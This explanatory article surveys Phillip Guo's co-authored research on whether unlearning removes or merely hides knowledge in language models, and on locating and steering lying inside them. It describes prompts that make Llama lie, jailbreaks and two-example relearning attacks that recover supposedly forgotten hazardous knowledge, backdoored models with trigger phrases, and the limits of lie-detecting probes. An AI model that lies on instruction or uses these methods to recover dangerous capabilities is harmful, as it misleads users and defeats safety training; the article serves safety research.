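# Phillip Guo's research on honesty and unlearning in language models

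## Who Phillip Guo is and what his papers ask

Phillip Guo is an early-career researcher in AI safety. He studies the internal workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially what happens inside them when developers try to train knowledge out of them. He co-authored five papers, first released in 2023 and 2024, on this subject and the related one of dishonesty. The question connecting them is whether a model that stops giving an answer has lost the knowledge behind it or has only stopped expressing that knowledge.

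Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and pick up some unwanted material, such as private data, copyrighted books and advice that would help someone build a weapon. The usual remedy is more training, after which the model no longer produces the unwanted text when a user asks for it in the ordinary way. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, concluded from earlier research that such training seems mostly to "suppress rather than remove" what a model can do. If that is right, a user with a cleverly worded prompt may still get the unwanted text, and so may anyone who has a copy of the model and trains it a little further.

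Dishonesty raises much the same question. A model that labels a true statement "False" may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and output the opposite, which is roughly what researchers in this field mean by a model lying. The output is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to test how the model answers under other instructions or examine its internals.

### Career and authorship

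Guo gives the University of Maryland as his affiliation on all five papers. The first, *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, is about finding and changing the patterns inside a model that track concepts such as honesty. Guo is one of its 21 authors, and one of five starred as equal contributors after the lead author, Andy Zou. Two of the other four, James Campbell and Richard Ren, were equal authors with Guo on the second paper, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), which looks for the parts of a model that matter when a prompt instructs it to lie. The three began the project at the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a course in the technical skills of AI safety research.

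The other three papers date from 2024 and are connected to MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs new researchers with mentors for twelve weeks in Berkeley. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model that was meant to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. Guo is one of three equal first authors, whose order was decided by a coin flip. He is also one of six core contributors to the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) on latent adversarial training, in which a model is trained while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. According to that paper's contribution statement, Guo led the experiments on unlearning Harry Potter, and he and Cindy Wu led those on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. MATS lists him as a fellow on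 its pages for both papers.

The last of the five is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, on choosing which parts of a model to retrain. Guo and Aaquib Syed contributed equally, and another coin flip put Guo first. The authors did part of this work during MATS too, after which Guo and colleagues published it at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. (*Representation Engineering* also has a MATS connection, but not through Guo: on its page for the paper by Zou and colleagues, the programme names Shashwat Goel and Annah Dombrowski as its fellows.)

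Aidan Ewart co-wrote all three 2024 papers, and Abhay Sheshadri and Aengus Lynch each co-wrote two. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, Guo lists his interests as "Interp, Unlearning, Editing", where "interp" is short for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. His profile also lists him as a member of a "Truthfulness & Deception Research Team" and of two groups for latent adversarial training. Guo's public views come mainly from joint papers, so his opinions usually can't be separated from those of his co-authors.

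### How a model answers a question about an athlete

Most of the technical vocabulary in these papers can be explained with the question "Which sport does this athlete play?" Guo and colleagues use it as a test case in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, with a list of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players that Neel Nanda and co-workers had used earlier. They phrase it as a sentence for the model to finish, such as "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of". The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It has answered correctly if "basketball" has the highest probability.

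The models in question are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In LLaMA-2-70b-chat, the model that Campbell and colleagues studied, this vector has 8,192 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Writing $x_i$ for the stream as it enters layer $i$, the stream that leaves the layer is

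$$x_{i+1} = x_i + a_i + m_i$$

where $a_i$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_i$ from its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. The example requires this because the athlete's name is in the middle of the sentence, while the answer has to appear after "of". The vector at "of" contains nothing specific to LeBron James until some head moves information there from the name. The heads in each layer run in parallel. LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 64 per layer, and each outputs 128 numbers at each position, which the model then projects back to the full width of the stream.

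An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately, using only the vector already there. If the vector at the end of the name encodes "LeBron James", an MLP layer can add "plays basketball" and other facts about him to it. Much factual recall in language models seems to happen this way. Drawing on work by Nanda and by Mor Geva and co-workers, Guo and colleagues distinguish fact lookup, in which earlier and middle MLP layers add a subject's attributes to the residual stream, from attribute extraction, in which later components pick out the attribute relevant to the question and turn it into an answer. On this account, a model could have "basketball" in its residual stream but never output the word, because something went wrong or someone intervened between lookup and extraction.

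### Reading and changing a model's activations

To check whether the sport is in the stream, researchers use a probe. This is a small classifier, separate from the model, which takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts some property from them. For one sport it can be as simple as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit to examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues fit one such classifier for each of the three sports and take whichever gives the highest value. They fit them on athletes whose sports the model should still recall, then apply them to the athletes it should have forgotten. The split is important, since a probe that had already seen the forgotten athletes with their correct sports might have memorised the answers by itself, and then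 its accuracy would say little about the model. Information that a probe can read off in this way, although the model does not output it, is latent knowledge.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The standard way to test whether the model uses it is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the LeBron James sentence and save its internal activations, then run it on the same sentence with the baseball player Derek Jeter in place of James. During the second run, they replace the output of a single component, such as one MLP layer at the end of the name, with its saved value from the first run and let the rest of the computation run normally. If the answer changes from "baseball" to "basketball", that component carried information the answer depends on. If the answer doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may carry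 the same information and compensate.

Campbell and colleagues applied the method to two runs on the same statement rather than on two different athletes. The system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told the model to be honest in one run and to lie in the other. The researchers copied activations from the honest run into the lying one.

### Unlearning, editing and refusing

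Suppose now that a developer wants the model to lose the fact about LeBron James. There are at least three things this could mean.

Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The facts or texts it should lose form the forget set, and those it should keep form the retain set. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained on the same data minus the unwanted part. Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion would cost far too much, so in practice developers start from the existing model and train it further. In their athlete experiments on unlearning, Guo and colleagues do so by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties:

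$$\alpha F + \beta R + \gamma T$$

The forget penalty $F$ is high when the model still gives the right sport for athletes in the forget set. The retain penalty $R$ is high when the model gets the sport wrong for the remaining athletes, and the text penalty $T$ is high when the model becomes worse at predicting ordinary text. The factors $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each penalty counts.

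The authors use a forget penalty based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. This penalty flattens out once $p$ is small. They point out that reversing normal training, which pushes $p$ down without limit, drives it far below its value in a model that had never come across the fact and does more damage elsewhere.

Fact editing changes the model so that it gives a new answer in place of the stored one, for instance that LeBron James plays baseball. Only the first term of the formula changes, so that training rewards the model for the new answer instead of penalising the old one. Editing is somewhat easier to assess than unlearning because there is a definite answer to look for. Researchers can check whether the model also answers "baseball" when the question takes a different form, such as multiple choice, and whether it now gives that answer for athletes nobody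 meant to edit.

A developer who trains a model to refuse wants it to decline a request, and does not necessarily care whether it could have answered. Sheshadri and colleagues train refusals by pairing each harmful request with a harmful reply and a refusal, then training the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply. In the athlete example, a model trained this way would reply that it cannot discuss LeBron James. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may well still encode his sport, which would be a failure of unlearning but not of refusal training.

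### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Asking the original question again is a weak test of unlearning, because the training targeted that question. Rewording the question is a better test, and using a probe is better still. Testers can also try relearning, in which they train the model further on a small amount of forget-set data and see how much of the lost knowledge returns. Lynch and colleagues consider it a warning sign if the model regains a disproportionate amount of knowledge from so little data.

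Retraining can teach a model a fact it had lost, such as that LeBron James plays basketball, so a correct answer after retraining doesn't show that the fact was still in the weights. Guo and colleagues therefore borrow a design from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They divide the forget set into two halves, retrain the model on the true answers for one half, and test it only on the other. A model that had really lost the facts could not work out the second half from the first, so it should do no better than guessing. If the untaught answers return as well, they were probably in the weights all along. The design works only when the facts are independent of one another. If every athlete in the forget set plays basketball, the model can infer the second half from the first, and a good score doesn't show that it had kept the facts.

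A model guessing blindly among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so one that gets the forgotten athletes wrong every time is not just guessing. Campbell and colleagues use this kind of reasoning in their definition of dishonesty. They argue that a model whose accuracy on true-or-false questions falls well below chance must have estimated the truth and then reversed it. The inference is less secure for unlearning and editing, where training may have taught the model a particular wrong answer for each name. A very low score could then mean either that the old fact is hidden or that a new one has replaced it, and distinguishing the two would take a probe or a relearning test.

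Even when these tests find no knowledge, they cannot prove that it is absent. Liu's definition of the ideal also has a loophole, since it admits a model that merely "behaves like" one retrained without the unwanted data. In later work outside Guo's group, Lee, Foote and colleagues built almost exactly such a model by training it to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information. They found that a few steps of further training could still undo the unlearning.

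## Finding and changing honesty inside a model

Guo's two papers from 2023 study dishonesty at different levels of detail. Zou and colleagues treat honesty as a pattern spread over the thousands of numbers in a model's activations, while Campbell and colleagues trace lying to particular attention heads. Zou and colleagues do not say who ran which experiments, so it is unclear which ones Guo worked on.

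### Representations before circuits

In 2023, most research into how language models work internally was mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field try to reverse-engineer a network into circuits, small groups of connected parts that carry out a task together. Zou and colleagues call this a bottom-up approach and propose working from the top down. They start from a concept such as honesty and find the pattern of activity that goes with it, without first identifying which parts of the model produce that pattern. The contrast comes from neuroscience, where one school explains thinking by the connections between neurons and another by the activity of whole populations of neurons.

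They argue against circuits partly because finding one takes a lot of manual work. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because researchers have removed whole layers from some networks and done surprisingly little damage. That evidence seems too weak to support that conclusion, since a network with backup circuits would also survive losing layers.

The top-down approach has its own assumption, that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find good support for this assumption for some concepts, but not for the claim that it holds for all.

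### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues find such directions with a method they call linear artificial tomography. To find one for honesty, they give the model a true statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They repeat this with many true statements. Because the statement is the same both times, any difference in its activations must come from the instruction.

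They run the model on both versions and save its activations at each token of the statement. (For a concept like truthfulness, as opposed to a behaviour like lying, they show the model a question and an answer followed by "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They then save only the activations at the last token, where the model is about to give its rating.)

It remains to turn the saved activations into a direction. If $h_i^+$ is the activation vector under the honest instruction and $h_i^-$ the matching one under the dishonest instruction, they compute

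$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

for each pair and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The factor $(-1)^i$ flips every other difference. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, and if all the differences ran from dishonest to honest, that step would subtract the very thing the researchers are looking for. The result is a "reading vector" $v$, and the honesty score of a new activation vector $x$ is the dot product $x \cdot v$. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The authors describe the procedure as unsupervised, although they do use a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction counts as honest.

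On more than 90% of new examples, Zou and colleagues could use the honesty direction to identify which of the two instructions the model had received. They then made a lie detector by summing the scores, with the sign reversed, over 20 middle layers at each token. In one demonstration, the model plays a student who got a D- and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. When asked what it would tell the teacher, the model admits to the D-. When told that it must avoid a bad grade, it claims a B+, and the detector responds more strongly.

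But the detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where the model was only discussing the temptation to lie, so it may respond to mentions of dishonesty as well as to dishonest answers. The demonstrations are a handful of examples with no measured error rate, and the authors leave a full evaluation to later work.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. A model with a mistaken belief can be honest but untruthful, so a test that only checks answers against the facts measures truthfulness rather than honesty.

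The researchers tried to separate ignorance from dishonesty on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The multiple-choice version is usually scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. LLaMA-2-Chat does badly on this measure at every size, scoring 31.0% with 7 billion parameters, 35.9% with 13 billion and 29.9% with 70 billion. When the researchers instead picked the answer that scored highest on a truthfulness direction, the largest model got 69.8%. They conclude that the model often has the right answer and "knowingly" gives another.

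"Knowingly" is a strong word here. A model trained on human writing will assign a high probability to a popular misconception because people often repeat it, which needn't involve anything like an intention to mislead. The result fits the paper's definition of dishonesty, in which a model's output differs from its belief, only if the direction represents the model's beliefs. If it represents something that merely correlates with true answers, the gap between 29.9% and 69.8% shows that the activations contain useful information about the answer, but doesn't show much about honesty.

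### Steering and editing with directions

The simplest way to test whether a direction affects behaviour is to add a multiple of the vector to the activations $R$ while the model is running, or subtract it:

$$R' = R \pm \alpha v$$

Researchers can also delete whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

$$R' = R - \frac{R \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

When Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vector, a model that had been answering honestly said that the world's highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector made a model name Everest even though they had told it to lie.

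The paper's main result is that a "contrast vector" raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 54.0%. The fixed direction from linear artificial tomography raised it only to 42.4%. The researchers compute the contrast vector afresh for every input. They run the input once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, then add a fraction of the difference to the activations in several layers. This takes more than three times the usual computation. A variant called LoRRA, which needs less computation, trains a small add-on to shift the activations in the same way and reached 47.5%. Asking the model to be truthful did not raise the score.

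A direction that detects a concept accurately may still be useless for steering a model. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. The direction found by logistic regression classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

They also used the method to edit a fact. They had the 13-billion-parameter model write sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in a copy of each, and extracted a direction from the difference. With that direction added, the model placed the tower in Rome. The edit also carried over to a different question: the model said the tower and the Louvre were not in the same place, which is consistent with the tower being in Rome and the Louvre still being in Paris. However, the evidence is a few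 printed examples. The method also doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit lasts only while the direction is being added.

In an experiment on memorised text, subtracting a "memorisation" direction cut the share of famous quotations that a LLaMA-2 model completed word for word from 89.3% to 37.9%, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The method suppresses an output fairly precisely without removing anything from the model.

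### Getting Llama to lie

Campbell and colleagues study a much narrower case in more detail. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements on six topics, including cities, animals and scientific facts, were true or false. To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers, they kept only statements that the far smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat classified correctly with a probability above 0.85.

Telling the model to lie was not enough to get consistent lies. Even with system prompts like one that began "You are an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence", the model leaned heavily towards "False" as its first word, mostly because of how it phrased its answers. When it lied about a true statement, it tended to start with "False!", but when it lied about a false one, it started with filler such as "That's simple!" before calling the statement true. The researchers were comparing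 the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, so the filler distorted the measurement.

They solved this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next word had to be the verdict. With these prefixes, the best lying prompts brought accuracy below 5% on both true and false statements, while honest prompts reached 95% or more. The prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model.

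### The flip around layer 23

The team then trained a probe on the output of every attention head to predict whether the statement was true. They trained probes under the honest prompt and tested them under the lying prompt, and vice versa.

In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, some with accuracy around 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%. Accuracy that far below chance means the probes were still picking up a signal, but with its meaning reversed. The weights of the honest and lying probes also went from pointing in similar directions to pointing in opposite ones. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model negates its estimate of the truth around layers 19 to 23.

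Activation patching from honest runs into lying ones pointed to the same layers. The researchers patched the attention heads of five layers at a time, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. In a separate test, they erased the information about truth that a linear probe could use, again from five layers at a time. Layers 19 to 23 were among the few where this substantially reduced the model's accuracy.

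Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find the important ones, the team patched all but one head at a time and checked whether accuracy on 50 scientific facts dropped. Only 46 heads made a difference. Patching just these, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, higher than patching all 320. The team suspects that some of the other heads work against the honest answer, or that copying too much adds noise. Patching the 46 heads only at the final token position gave 8.8% accuracy, so much of the relevant processing happens at earlier positions.

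### Do the 46 heads work elsewhere?

The team selected the heads using 50 scientific facts and the prompt labeled 2fii. The full set of scientific facts includes those 50, so other topics and prompts are a fairer test. The table below uses the paper's labels, in which the number stands for the system prompt, "f" for a plain question asking whether the statement is true or false, and the Roman numeral for the prefix.

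| Lying prompt and topic | Honest model | Lying model | Lying model with 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2fii, Facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| 2fii, Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |
| 6fiii, Facts | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% |
| 6fiii, Inventions | 93.7% | 7.9% | 89.0% |
| 6fiii, Elements | 89.2% | 19.4% | 91.4% |

Patching succeeds most clearly on prompt 6fiii. This prompt tells the model to answer "in a lying manner" and uses a different prefix from the one in the search, yet patching raises accuracy on scientific facts from 2.5% to 98.1%, almost the honest level. On chemical elements, the patched model does slightly better than the honest model.

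The clearest failure in the table is on inventions, under the same prompt that the team used to choose the heads. Patching raises accuracy there from 19.7% to 40.2%, only a third of the way to the honest model's 81.1%. The topic can't be the whole reason, because the patched model reaches 89.0% accuracy on inventions under prompt 6fiii. Campbell and colleagues note that patching often generalises badly where the unpatched models were already less reliably honest or dishonest.

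Patching in the opposite direction, from a lying run into an honest one, also had uneven results. With prompt 2fii, it cut the honest model's accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5%. With prompt 5fii, which asks for answers "in a deceptive manner", accuracy fell only to 71.1%, compared with 8.2% for the unpatched lying model. Under that prompt, patching the 46 heads could mostly undo lying but not produce it, so other parts of the model probably contribute to it.

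Campbell and colleagues caution that what flips could be the model's estimate of the truth, its intention to lie, or just the word it is about to output. An honest model says "True" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained on honest runs could have learned to detect either the truth or the coming answer. A probe that had learned the answer would appear to reverse when the model lies, even if the model's estimate of the truth had not changed.

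One of the team's own prompts might have helped resolve this ambiguity. Prompt 3 doesn't mention lying and instructs the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. But the model mostly failed to follow it and still got 81.1% of the scientific facts right, so there was no reliable reversal to compare with the lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) later ran into the same ambiguity. Its probes, fitted to a model playing an ally in a game, read the true answer at middle layers, and their readings inverted only at later layers.

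### Directions and heads compared

A direction is easier to use than a set of heads because researchers can compute it once and apply it to free-form text on any subject. However, it doesn't tell them which parts of the model produce the pattern. Patching heads shows where the information passes through, at least for one kind of question. But it isn't useful as a remedy for lying, because it has to copy from an honest run on the same question, which already contains the honest answer.

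Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoided this by switching heads off instead of replacing their outputs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that it normally answers correctly. Setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced instructed lying to about the rate of the model's ordinary mistakes. They also steered the same model with a direction, which raised its rate of honest answers from 20% to 60% when it was told to lie. The steering lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%. Removing a few heads worked better than steering on these short factual questions. Steering has the advantage of adjustable strength, which Huan and colleagues used in a simulated sales conversation to trade honesty against sales.

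### Honesty probes and steering in harder settings

It is doubtful that such probes detect lies outside these simple set-ups. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing kinds of probe, including the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues, on Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a truthful answer above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false answer higher.

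The honesty direction scored 0.921 when the false answers came from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. In that test, all the truthful answers came from the ordinary assistant, so a probe could do well just by recognising the system prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.824.

The worst result came from a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the correct answer used round ones. The honesty direction scored 0.069, which means it almost always rated the wrong answer as more honest.

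The way Zou and colleagues extracted the direction may explain this. They used only true statements, so every statement that followed an instruction to be dishonest contradicted that instruction. Their method therefore couldn't separate the contrast between honesty and dishonesty from the contrast between following an instruction and breaking it.

Better training data seems to help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts and added cases in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test, as expected, because they had designed the data to prevent this confusion. Its score of 0.976 on the role-played falsehoods with a shared prompt is more impressive, since it had not been trained on those characters. The authors still expect other confusions to turn up.

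More encouragingly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect deception even when the transcript shows no sign of it. In one test, a model chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then switched to another when given a hint, without mentioning the hint.

Steering has worked reasonably well for reducing lying but has not stopped it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether pressure makes models contradict the beliefs they otherwise state. LoRRA, the add-on from *Representation Engineering*, made models more honest on this benchmark but did not completely prevent lying. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that newer steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on the same benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known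 or provided facts and smaller on scenarios less like those used to develop the steering, such as scenarios about statistics.

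## Testing whether knowledge is gone, and training against internal attacks

In 2024 Guo and his co-authors moved from dishonesty to unlearning, starting with the Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues tested.

### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made the "Who's Harry Potter" model in 2023 from LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They replaced names and other telltale details in text from the Harry Potter world with generic ones, then trained the model on the result.

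They measured its forgetting with a score called Familiarity. The model completes passages about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 grades each completion from 0 to 3 for knowledge of the books that was not already in the prompt. A completion with a name or detail unique to the series gets a 3 and counts as 1 point. One that only fits the theme, such as by mentioning wizards, gets a 2 and counts as 0.2. Lower grades count as zero, and the final score is the average. The unlearned model scored 77% below the original.

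Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstated how well the method worked. A model can score high only by writing Harry Potter vocabulary, which the training had taught it to avoid, so in principle it could remember the whole plot and still score close to zero. The team also surveyed 17 earlier works and found that none had tried other languages or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), and only one had tried relearning.

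### Eight tests of forgetting

Three of the team's eight tests changed the prompt and measured Familiarity again. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored lower than the original, so the forgetting seems to have carried over to those languages. But the comparison is weak because the original model also scored badly in both. Jailbreaks raised the unlearned model's score modestly. Adding a plot summary or the opening lines of the first book to the prompt also raised it.

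For the relearning test, the team trained both models on excerpts from the first three books. After about 8,000 sentences, or 10% of the series, the unlearned model scored close to where the original had started, although the original still scored higher after the same training. This result is hard to interpret because training on that much text also teaches a model a lot of the vocabulary that Familiarity counts.

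The fifth test used 1,239 trivia questions, and the apparent forgetting mostly disappeared. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and was not far behind on questions with two options. A model only has to output "A" or "B" to answer a two-option question, so a learned habit of avoiding Harry Potter words doesn't interfere.

The team also trained probes on the residual stream, one per layer, to identify the right option. When the wrong option was easy to reject, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. With more plausible wrong options, they were somewhat less accurate on the unlearned model, but still more accurate than the original model's own answers. (Probes trained without labelled answers gave erratic results.) The harder questions are better evidence of retained knowledge, since a probe might solve the easy ones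 by detecting which option sounds more like Harry Potter. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model never trained on the books, which would have shown how accurate the probes could be through guesswork alone.

The last two tests checked whether unlearning did more than a prompt could and whether it damaged related knowledge. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but by less than unlearning had. The team also measured familiarity with five related subjects, and the unlearned model scored lower on four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

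The model had learned fairly general habits of not writing about Harry Potter, but it kept much of the knowledge it needed to answer questions about the books.

### Training against an internal adversary

If an unwanted ability is still in the network, some change to the activations should bring it out. Targeted latent adversarial training uses an automated adversary to search for such a change, then trains the model to behave well despite it.

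Suppose that $f_\theta$ stands for the model's layers up to some point and $g_\theta$ for the rest, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. For a prompt $x$, let $y$ be the output the developer wants and $\tilde{y}$ the unwanted one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to produce the given output. The adversary looks for a vector $\delta$ to add to the activations:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

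The developer then adjusts the weights to make the wanted output likely while that vector is in place:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y\big)$$

The adversary finds $\delta^*$ in small steps, each making the unwanted output more likely. Whenever the vector grows longer than $\epsilon$, the procedure shrinks it back to that length. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely and force almost any output, which would reveal little about what the model knows. The two searches alternate, and the developer mixes in training on ordinary text, without an adversary, to protect the model's other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit.

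Most earlier adversarial training instead searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. That search is slow because a prompt consists of separate tokens, whereas activations can change by any small amount. The researchers also hoped that attacks on activations would generalise better, since a model's internal layers represent more abstract features than its input does.

Untargeted latent adversarial training already existed. Its adversary maximises the loss on the desired output $y$, which pushes the model away from good behaviour but not towards any particular bad behaviour. In the team's jailbreak experiments, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks, and much worse against two. However, it harmed general performance less.

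The targeted version worked well against jailbreaks and backdoors. Adding it to refusal training on Llama-3-8B, along with a related method that perturbs the input embeddings, cut the success rate of one automated prompt-rewriting attack from 14.3% to 3.3%. On Llama-2, it matched or beat a method based on adversarial prompts on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The team also tested five models with backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch a model to harmful behaviour. Ordinary preference training without knowledge of the triggers mostly failed to remove the backdoors, but combining it with latent adversarial training removed them from all five models.

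### Harry Potter again

Guo led the next experiment, which again tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The team first strengthened the original method by training the model away from the real text as well as towards the generic version. They then added an adversary that perturbed the model's activations to make the real text easier to predict. The table shows MMLU accuracy and Familiarity under different prompts. Lower Familiarity means more forgetting.

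| Model | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Plot summary | Book excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" recipe | 0.463 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Strengthened recipe | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Strengthened, with latent adversarial training | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Latent adversarial training gave the lowest Familiarity in every column, and its gain over the strengthened recipe was clearest when the prompt contained a plot summary. It lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points. But in a variant that changed only a small add-on to the weights and fitted the adversary's limits to how the activations naturally vary, the original recipe did better than the adversarial one on prompts with summaries and excerpts.

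The choice of measure is a bigger weakness. The experiment relies on Familiarity, a score that *Eight Methods* had criticised earlier that year, even though all five people who wrote *Eight Methods* also worked on this paper. Without trivia questions or probes, the experiment shows that the model became harder to prompt into writing about Harry Potter, but it doesn't show that the model knew less about the books.

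### Relearning from two examples

The WMDP experiments, which Guo co-led, are a better test of forgetting. The team trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to forget documents about biology and cybersecurity, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. The test had a different format from the training, so the model could not pass by avoiding particular phrasings. Random guessing would score 25%.

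They tried two existing unlearning methods, each with and without latent adversarial training. Gradient ascent, in the softened form based on $\log(1-p)$ described earlier, makes the forget-set text less likely. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations instead. With $h(t)$ for the activations of the model in training at a chosen layer and $h_0(t)$ for those of the original model, it minimises

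$$\lVert h(t_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(t_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(t_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2$$

averaged over tokens. Here $u$ is a random vector that stays fixed during training, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term sends activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. The adversary in both cases tries to make the forget-set text predictable again.

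The team then attacked each model with a very small relearning test. They drew two examples from the forget set, trained on the same pair up to 20 times, and recorded the highest score along the way. To express the result as a share of the lost accuracy, take what the model regained and divide it by what unlearning had removed. The original model scored 0.625 on biology. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.374, and retraining raised it to 0.630:

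$$\frac{0.630-0.374}{0.625-0.374} = \frac{0.256}{0.251} \approx 102\%$$

Retraining on two examples therefore undid the unlearning completely. With latent adversarial training, the score fell further, to 0.269, and retraining raised it to 0.554, recovering about 80% of the loss. The table also includes the cybersecurity results for RMU.

| Method and test | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share regained |
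|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 0.625 | 0.374 | 0.630 | 102% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.554 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 0.432 | 0.284 | 0.350 | 45% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.432 | 0.244 | 0.310 | 35% |

Averaged over both methods and both subjects, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

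These percentages slightly overstate how well latent adversarial training resisted relearning. In absolute terms, the adversarially trained model in the biology example regained 28.5 percentage points, more than the 25.6 regained after plain gradient ascent. In the cybersecurity example, both models regained 6.6 points. The percentages are lower in these two comparisons because latent adversarial training had removed more. The adversarially trained models still ended with lower scores, which matters in practice.

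The experiment is also strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. Two passages cannot contain the answers to a thousand questions, so nearly everything the model regained must already have been in its weights.

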